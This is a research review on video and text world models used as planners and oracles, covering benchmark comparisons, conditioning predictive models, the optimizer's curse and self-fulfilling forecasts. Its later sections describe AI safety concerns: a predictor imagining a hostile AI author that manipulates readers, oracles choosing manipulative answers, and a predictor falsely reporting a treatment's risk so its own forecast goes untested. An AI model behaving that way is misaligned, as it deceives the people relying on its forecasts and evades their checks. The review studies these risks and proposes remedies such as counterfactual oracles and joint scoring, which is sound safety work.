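|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing one block to another (5 tasks) | 14.4% | 45.2% | 81.6% |
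| Stacking cubes (3 tasks) | 45.3% | 46.7% | 76.0% |
| Two pushes in a row (4 tasks) | 4% | 4% | 56% |

Predicting answers worked better in every task, but the two systems also search for actions differently. The answer model can calculate directly how to change an action to make "yes" more likely. The video system tried 16 samples in each of ten rounds, because more would have taken too long. The answer model also started from a large pretrained model, while Berg and colleagues trained the video model for this comparison. The table therefore compares complete systems, and the difference in what they predict may explain only part of the gap.

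The training data for the answer model may also have helped. Blocks seldom touch, so a model trained on the raw data could do well by always answering "no". Berg and colleagues removed this prior by balancing the yes and no answers for each type of question, but as a result the model's probabilities no longer match how often things happen. Suppose two blocks really touch in 5% of cases and the model, trained on balanced data, gives an 80% chance. That is 4-to-1 evidence for contact. Combining it with the real prior odds of 1 to 19 gives odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. This difference matters to someone who wants to know the chance of contact, but not to a planner that only ranks actions.

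### Does a better video generator help?

In *World-In-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested different world models with the same tasks and planner. In one task, an agent in a simulated building has to identify a partly hidden object. In another, it has to find the spot where a given photo was taken. A vision-language model proposes several routes, and a program translates each into an input the world model accepts, such as a text prompt or a list of actions. The world model generates the views along each route, the vision-language model picks the best route, and the agent moves and plans again.

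The table gives success rates before and after further training on recorded actions and the views that followed.

| World model | Identifying objects, before → after | Finding the spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% |
| Wan 2.1, 14B | 58.3% → 62.6% | 38.2% → 45.1% |
| Wan 2.2, 14B | 59.5% → 62.4% | 43.1% → 46.5% |
| Wan 2.2, 5B | 55.4% → 56.3% | 38.9% → 38.9% |
| Runway Gen-4 | 64.8% (no further training) | not tested |

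Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on action data helps more than switching to a stronger generator. The results for identifying objects support this: training Wan 2.1 added 4.4 points, while replacing it with the newer Wan 2.2 added 1.3. For finding the spot, the gains were 7.0 and 4.9 points, a difference of three episodes out of 144. Runway Gen-4 is an exception, because it had the best score for identifying objects with text prompts and no extra training.

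The extra training also changed how the Wan models received each route, from a text prompt to the actions themselves. The gain could come from the new data, the new input format or both.

Zhang and colleagues also found that success rose more clearly with controllability than with visual quality. They measured controllability as the similarity between the predicted view and the real view after the same actions. A model therefore scores higher if it correctly predicts what an unseen room looks like, so the measure reflects prediction accuracy as well as how closely the model follows the commanded actions.

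Here too, the best way to read the predictions depended on the task. When the agent had to find the spot, choosing the route whose predicted view looked most like the photo raised Wan 2.1's success rate from 45.1% to 48.6%. Comparing whole pictures probably works for navigation because the entire view changes as the agent moves, whereas the obstacles in *ForeSay* filled only a small part of the picture.

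The world models helped much less when the robot had to handle objects. The best one raised the vision-language planner's success rate from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more episodes out of 200. One model raised a weaker control program's success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%, but that was only about as good as the vision-language planner without a world model.

### Movement commands written as text

Numeric commands can be written as ordinary text, which may help if a network has trouble learning a new kind of input. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model trained from scratch on text, images and video. The model receives four frames from a moving robot, followed by the distance and rotation of the robot's next movement written as digits, and generates the view after that movement. It has no special parts for actions. To plan a route, the system predicts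 the results of 120 action sequences and looks for one whose final view resembles a goal picture.

Adding ordinary video to the training data helped more than adding more navigation data. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video planned more accurate routes than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. In another experiment, with 200 billion tokens in total, performance stopped improving once navigation data made up about 1% of the mix. The model seems to learn from ordinary video how views change, and then needs only a little navigation data to connect those changes with commands.

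The model also accepts commands that weren't in its training data, such as "get out of the shadow!" Tong and colleagues give examples but no success rate. They also didn't train a matching model with numeric inputs, so the experiment shows that text commands can work for navigation but not whether they work better than numbers. A movement across the floor takes only a few numbers to describe, and the model might have more difficulty with the exact position of a gripper.

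### Medium, interface or data?

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the interface. In *Grounded World Model*, giving commands as numbers instead of drawings, with nothing else changed, cut success on new tasks from 87% to 24%. More data of the same kind would probably not have closed that gap. With only 144 demonstrations, a twelfth of the full set, the version with drawings still reached 72%, three times the success rate of the version with numbers on the full set.

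A good interface lets a model distinguish two commands, but the model must still learn from its data what each one leads to. CureWM kept the robot models' architecture and interface the same, and training them on examples of failure made them better at predicting which actions fail.

The effect of the medium is harder to isolate, because the pixel models in these studies also differ from their rivals in other ways. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing a single model that can produce both text and pictures. On tasks that suit visual prediction, the model did significantly better when it could generate pictures between its written reasoning steps than when it reasoned in words alone. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* gave a language model and a video model the same puzzles, each in its own medium, and trained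 a small add-on for each model. The video model needed fewer examples to learn tasks such as route planning and cellular automata, which are grids that change by fixed rules. Pixels are therefore not a handicap for every kind of prediction, and may help when the answer depends on spatial layout.

Text has an advantage when most of the picture is irrelevant, as on a phone screen. In *MobileWorldBench*, Li and colleagues had an agent describe the result of each possible tap before choosing one. A fine-tuned text predictor raised its success rate on Android tasks from 46.9% to 54.3%. Scoring the taps without predicting their results gave 49.1%, so the predictions account for some of the gain. Li and colleagues didn't run the same agent with predicted screenshots. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) covers both text and image predictors but measures their accuracy on different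 benchmarks, so those scores can't be compared.

### The same physical question in words and in video

No published study appears to have asked a language model and a video generator the same physical what-if questions with the same information and scoring, though several come close.

*PhysicsMind* (2026) uses the same physical set-ups, such as a lever, for written questions and for video generation. Video generation was consistently harder. But different models did the two tasks, and saying which side of a lever goes down takes far less detail than showing it.

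Guessing can widen this kind of gap. *WorldBench* (2026) tests video generators and also includes written questions about 181 of its videos for vision-language models. Each question is true-or-false or has up to four options, so random guessing would get at least a quarter of them right on average, while a video generator has no options to choose from.

*Physically Viable World Models* (2026) asks GPT-5.5 what will happen in a pictured scene and uses LTX-2 as its video baseline. It judges GPT-5.5's answers qualitatively, so it gives no pair of success rates to compare. *MMGR* (2025) tests video generators on physical scenes, but it runs its text-only Gemini baselines only on the abstract puzzles.

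A language model that answers questions about the physical world in words may still predict poorly what happens next. According to *DynaPix* (2026), recent tests found that vision-language models describe a current scene much better than they predict how it continues.

The best design so far compares video generators with people. In *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026), participants see the last frame before an event and a description that doesn't reveal the outcome, then write down what they expect to happen. The researchers sort these answers, the generated videos and the real recording into the same set of outcomes. Runway and Veo get the same frame and description as the participants. Giving both to a language model as well would add the missing comparison between video generators and language models. Researchers would need to run each model several times per scene and include scenes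 with unusual outcomes.

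## What the evidence means for using predictors as oracles

The planners in the last section used predictions of the next few seconds on a table or in a corridor. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose using predictions of much larger situations. The user describes a world in which somebody has done useful work, and the model predicts what that person would have written. For AI safety research, their main example, a user could condition a model on a researcher starting a project, then ask for the report from a year later. They think this is the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level out of such models, because predicting data is a simple objective, and training is more likely to produce a model that actually has its intended objective when that objective is simple.

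Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version on GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model generated text saying that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is a research group in the field), the output said that the report presents a full solution. The condition changed the output, but the sample did not include the solution, and they say they can't tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

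### Predictors and their cameras

Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor as a model of the world seen through a camera, meaning any process that turns the world into data. For a language model, the camera is the whole procedure that collects text from the internet, filters it and splits it into tokens. To predict this text well, a language model must partly model the hidden facts behind it, such as who wrote an article and what had just happened. When given some text as a condition, the model infers which states of the world would most likely have produced it, then predicts what else the camera would record in those states.

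In this picture, a model that also takes images and video is the same kind of predictor, with data that covers more of the world. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a user can supply nearly any observation as a condition, such as a page on a particular website or the view from a camera above a researcher's desk. They know that current models can't be conditioned this freely. For example, writing "New York Times" at the top of a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model predicts an article that really appeared on the newspaper's site.

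The assumption requires that users can enter the condition and that the prediction then changes to match it. Entering the condition is easy with text, since a sentence can describe almost anything. Leading language models also accept most premises, even false ones, but they are much less reliable at working out what follows from a premise that contradicts common knowledge.

Both parts are harder with video. Generators usually failed to show impossible events, but those tests used written captions rather than camera recordings. The opening seconds of a real recording are closer to what Hubinger and colleagues have in mind. Physics-IQ uses such openings, and even the best system tested on it by June 2026 scored well below a second take of the same experiment. Those experiments were also fairly ordinary. To ask about an unusual case this way, the user needs a picture of it, which may not exist.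 The user can make one with an image editor, as the Gemini Robotics Team did for its altered scenes, but then someone has to decide every visible detail.

The camera picture therefore accurately describes what these models are trained to do, but it is a poor guide to how well they can be controlled. Widening the camera to cover more kinds of data adds new kinds of condition, but doesn't make them as effective as text. Better prediction wouldn't necessarily make the future models that Hubinger and colleagues are writing about easier to control. Physics-IQ scores have doubled since the first models, but a robot model that has seen only one action per situation could fit the same recordings better and still ignore the action.

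### What the camera shows and what is true

Even if a model follows every condition, the user can't condition on a fact, only on what a camera would record. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, and use the example of a diamond in a vault. A user can ask what happens if the camera shows a diamond in the vault, but the camera would show the same thing if a thief had taken the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens.

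A sentence in a news report and a frame of video leave different things open.

| | Sentence in a news report | Video frame |
|---|---|---|
| What it settles | that somebody made a certain claim | what was visible from one place at one instant |
| What it leaves open about the scene | most physical detail, such as where things stood | speed, weight, friction, contents, anything out of view |
| What it leaves open about the source | error, lies, jokes, fiction, a wrong date | staging, editing, animation, footage played backwards |

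A written report that a cup slipped because it was wet gives the reader a cause that a video frame might not show, but the reader has to trust the writer. The frame shows exactly where the cup and the gripper were, but the cause could still be water, a weak grip or a heavy cup. A model has to fill in whatever the condition leaves out from its prior, so the user has the least control over those details.

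For everyday conditions, filling gaps from the prior is harmless and even useful. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an earlier post about the same idea, notes that a request for a lot of paperclips will probably get a story about someone buying them in a shop. The model's output describes a likely world that fits the condition, and such a world is usually dull. Rare conditions are more of a problem, because the most likely explanation for a surprising observation is often that the observation is mistaken.

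Suppose an engineer wants to know how a warehouse would run if its robots never dropped anything. The engineer gives a predictor the opening of an annual report: "Our robots handled a million cups this year without dropping one." The table uses invented but plausible figures for three possible causes of this statement.

| What really happened | How common beforehand | Chance of such a report | Share, given the report | Chance of no broken cups in the bins | Share, given both |
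|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robots dropped nothing | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 6% | 90% | 73% |
| The drop sensor was broken | 1 in 500 | 50% | 67% | 1% | 9% |
| Someone falsified the records | 1 in 2,000 | 80% | 27% | 5% | 18% |

Each entry in the fourth column is the product of the two entries before it, divided by the sum of those products. From the report alone, a good predictor gives only a 6% chance that the robots were perfect. Its continuation will most likely describe an ordinary warehouse with a broken sensor, and perhaps the discovery of the fault in March. If the engineer reads this continuation as a forecast for perfect robots, the forecast will be badly wrong, even though the model did what it was trained to do.

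Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding more observations, which can work well. In the last column, the condition also includes an inspection that found no broken cups in the bins, and perfect robots become the most likely explanation. But more observations don't rule out a cause that can produce all of them. If whoever falsified the records always emptied the bins too, the inspection would raise the share for falsified records from 27% to 81%.

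Hubinger and colleagues worry most that asking for research better than people could produce makes it more likely that the imagined author is an AI system, possibly a hostile one that wrote the text to manipulate its readers. In the same way, an exceptionally strong chess game pointed to a human champion in 1990 but to a computer in 2022. A hostile system could fake any observation the user adds to the condition. They conclude that a condition is unsafe if the model assigns it a lower probability than the existence of such a system. They offer little direct evidence beyond one GPT-3.5 sample, an article about AI that ended with a statement that an AI had written it.

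A model can also misidentify the kind of document or recording it is given. It might treat a video with subtle violations of physics as an animated film, or a very unlikely text as a prompt that somebody made up. Future dates are another difficulty, which matters for an oracle because many what-if questions are about the future. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper excerpts as fake when they were dated after 2022, and as genuine when the same text had an earlier date. But the model handled dates poorly in general, since it also accepted a report of snow in New York in July, and it is now several generations old. They suggest labeling every training document with its true date and web address, so that a user can later ask for a document with a future date from a reliable source.

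### Conditioning on facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to close the gap between reports and facts. The design rewrites ordinary text as statements about who claimed what, and reserves plain factual statements for direct measurements, proofs and program outputs. For each claim x, the model must also estimate a separate hidden variable, "x is true". The engineer could then ask about a warehouse where the robots dropped nothing, rather than one where someone reported that they dropped nothing.

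So far the proposal lists requirements but has no finished algorithm for rewriting the text. It also relies on the model learning to distinguish true claims from frequently repeated ones in subjects where the training data contain hardly any direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have beliefs that never appear in its written statements, which is part of a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

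Even when an engineer conditions a predictor on a fact, the condition doesn't specify what caused the fact. If the condition is that a warehouse's robots dropped nothing all year, the most likely explanation may be that the warehouse was closed for repairs. To find out what better robots would do, the engineer needs an intervention that changes only the robots.

### Would this plan work?

People using an oracle will often describe a plan and ask whether it would succeed. A model with optimism bias tends to predict success for good and bad plans alike, so its prediction of success provides little information. Good video quality makes the bias harder to notice.

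Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) found in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* that more realistic video predictions can lead to worse decisions. They had world models predict a video for each action a robot arm could take, chose an action mainly by how close its video came to the goal, and then checked the real outcome. They measured regret, which is 0 for the best available action and 1 for an action picked at random. A standard model made more realistic videos than a version they had repaired, but its regret was 3.1 times as high. In one example, the standard model's video was sharp and showed the arm reaching its target, but the action missed when it was carried out. The repaired model's video was blurred and showed a ghostly second arm, but it led to the best action.

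In a block-pushing task, the 22% of decisions whose videos scored best on PSNR, a measure of pixel similarity, had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. The difference probably reflects which models and training sets produced the high-scoring videos, because PSNR had almost no relation to regret among the decisions of any single model. Image quality therefore doesn't help to tell good decisions from bad ones.

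Regret depended much more on how often the training data contained the actions the task needed. Averaged over four tasks, the standard model's regret was 0.13 when 25% of the recordings departed from the robot's usual action, 0.26 when 5% did, and 0.69 when 0.5% did. This matters for oracles because they are most useful for plans nobody has tried, which have the least data behind them.

### Why searching over plans selects errors

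Suppose a user compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted success rate. If every plan actually succeeds half the time, and the predictions are right on average but have independent random errors of about 10 percentage points, the user will pick the plan whose success rate is most overestimated. The table shows the average result, calculated from the expected maximum of normally distributed errors.

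| Plans compared | Predicted success of the winner | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% |

The optimism in this example comes from the search, not from a bias in the model. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named the effect and argued that decision analysts had paid too little attention to it.

Real plans differ in quality, so searching usually does some good. Suppose the real success rates also vary by about 10 points around 50%. The best-looking of 100 plans then has a predicted success rate of about 85% and a real one of about 68%, which is better than a random plan's but 17 points below the prediction. Smith and Winkler's remedy moves each prediction towards the average by an amount that depends on how large the errors are. Here, half of the variation in the predictions is error, so the correction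 halves the best-looking plan's lead over the average and gives the right answer, 68%.

The correction is harder when some predictions are less accurate than others. Suppose 100 familiar plans each succeed 60% of the time and have prediction errors of 5 points, while 100 strange plans each succeed 30% of the time and have prediction errors of 20 points. On average, the highest predicted success rate will be about 73% among the familiar plans and about 80% among the strange ones. The search will therefore usually choose a strange plan, which is half as likely to succeed as a familiar plan picked at random.

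Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, found this kind of failure in simulated robot tasks such as opening a door. Their planner scores a plan by how close its predicted result comes to a picture of the goal. The same score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to the actual results, but only 0.54, close to guessing, when applied to the model's predictions. On 168 new tasks, averaging the 30 most similar recorded demonstrations without the model solved 127, while using the model to choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

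More searching can still be the right remedy when the model is accurate. Jia and colleagues examined 20 failures in a task about pushing a T-shaped block. In 17 of them, the model ranked a known solution above all 900 plans they had recorded from the search. The search had missed a good plan that the model would have ranked highest. The danger of searching more depends on how large the model's errors are compared with the real differences between plans.

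Not every study finds that stronger search widens the gap between predicted and actual results. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), the predicted results were too optimistic by similar amounts for all the planners, and the gap was not clearly different for a planner that optimises more directly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when the set of possible control programs is large enough, an imperfect model will almost always rank some pair of them in the wrong order. The proof doesn't show that a search will find such a pair or that the mistake will be costly. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a model avoids a relaxed version of the error.

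### Predictions that change what they predict

The calculations so far assume that the answer has no effect on the outcome. But people act on forecasts, and their actions can make a forecast come true or prevent it from doing so. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that a capable oracle rewarded for accuracy would exploit this by choosing answers that manipulate its readers. They proposed a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read the answer.

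It works through occasional erasures. Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance that a machine hides the answer from everyone. If so, the machine waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward. In symbols, the reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the machine hid the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the true outcome, o is the oracle's answer and S is a score that is highest on average for an honest forecast. The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer influenced nobody, so it gains nothing by manipulating people.

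Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. For that company, the only prediction that comes true when people read it is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network learned to predict perfectly what companies would earn if nobody read its predictions, and was wrong whenever people did read them.

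Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual oracle describes the wrong situation, one in which the user doesn't read the answer. But more than one forecast can stay true after publication. In Heitzig's example, a forecast of a start-up's chances affects its investors, so a forecast of either 10% or 90% would turn out to be correct once announced. An oracle that picks one of them therefore sets the company's chances. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule that leaves it no discretion.

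For warnings, the useful answer is the counterfactual one, which predicts what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that help them prevent the outcomes they predict. For example, an oracle might predict that a bridge would collapse if nobody read the warning, and an engineer who reads it can then repair the bridge.

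Asking about each option separately doesn't remove the problem either. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital whose patients have a 90% risk of death without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor rewarded only for accuracy scores better on a 90% risk than on a 20% risk, because the outcome is more certain. This gives it an incentive to report falsely that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care, the forecast for untreated patients proves accurate, and the false forecast is never tested. Hudson proves that scoring two or more predictors against each other removes this incentive, provided they all have access to the true probabilities.

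These incentives arise when someone selects or trains a system based on how its published forecasts turn out. Ordinary training on old data doesn't reward influence, because the model's predictions can't change data that already exists. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat it as an open question how a model trained this way would handle its own influence when asked about the future.

### What better control would leave unsolved

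A perfectly controllable predictor would show the feather landing before the bowling ball whenever prompted to. It would still describe the broken sensor in the warehouse, because that is the correct response to the report. Better control might even make such mistakes more common, since users could ask about stranger observations and get fluent answers.

More reliable steering would not change the effect that publishing a forecast has on what happens. Recordings alone still couldn't, in general, show what would have happened after a different action, a limit that *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes for driving. And a search over many plans will still select plans that look good because of the predictor's remaining errors, however closely each prediction follows its plan.

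### Narrow questions

One response to these problems is to rely less on the oracle. In the table of identical plans, comparing ten plans instead of 1,000 cuts the average exaggeration from 32 points to 15. *CriticJEPA* (2026) takes this approach with robots and argues that world models are better at judging plans from other sources than at searching for their own, because a search favours inputs for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

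Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that can only choose from a short list of safe answers, such as yes and no. This limits how much it can manipulate anyone, but a one-word answer can still be self-fulfilling. They recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same once it is announced. Hubinger and colleagues similarly advise users to stop raising their demands once the answers stop improving, because asking for work beyond the model's ability brings no benefit and makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write.

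### Checks against reality

Testing some of the predictions is the most direct way to measure their errors. Kim and colleagues use the training data and held-out recordings to estimate whether a model has enough evidence for a decision. In the block-pushing task, decisions that passed this check had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Only 22% passed, so a cautious user would have had no trustworthy answer for the other 78%.

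When the check fails, the method collects new recordings of the missing actions. Adding 300 of them cut regret in the least familiar cases from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 recordings of the robot's usual behaviour cut it only to 0.38.

Such checks are easy for pushing blocks but hard for most large questions. A counterfactual oracle can't usefully predict whether a medical treatment works unless someone tests the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. For choosing between research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random one, then comparing the results. This costs twice as much as funding one project, and a single comparison is weak evidence.

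### Trained-in failures

Training on failures addresses the cause of optimism bias. Douglas and colleagues describe a model trained only on the records of a stock trader who always makes a profit. Like the model in the prize game, it lacks the expert's private knowledge and predicts success whatever it does. It needs records of trades that lost money. CureWM supplied examples of failure for robots, though training on one object didn't help with another.

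This limits what the remedy can do for an oracle, because nobody can run a thousand failed versions of a new economic policy. Text has an advantage because people have written at length about bankruptcies, lost wars and collapsed bridges, but these accounts are also observations, written by people who knew the outcome.

### A language model with a simulator

A language model can accept an abstract or unusual premise, and a physics simulator applies the same rules to every case. A combined system could have the language model turn a question into an explicit set-up of positions, weights and motor commands, run the simulator, and then explain the result in words. The user could inspect the set-up before trusting the answer. For example, if the language model had assumed that a cup was empty, the user could tell from the weight listed for the cup, whereas a generated video might never reveal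 that assumption.

The design by Bengio and colleagues offers some support for this, because it treats the result of an executed program as a fact. But the result is a fact about the program, so if the simulator gets friction wrong, the answer will be wrong for every wet cup, and a search over plans will favour grips that work only with the simulator's friction. Replacing the simulator with a learned world model would cover more situations but bring back the problems with unusual actions. The language model can also make mistakes in translation, as GPT-4 did with simple arithmetic in text games. Running the same set-up on a real robot a few times would show which part was at fault, since the user could check the language model's figures against the real positions and weights, and the simulator's motion against the real motion.
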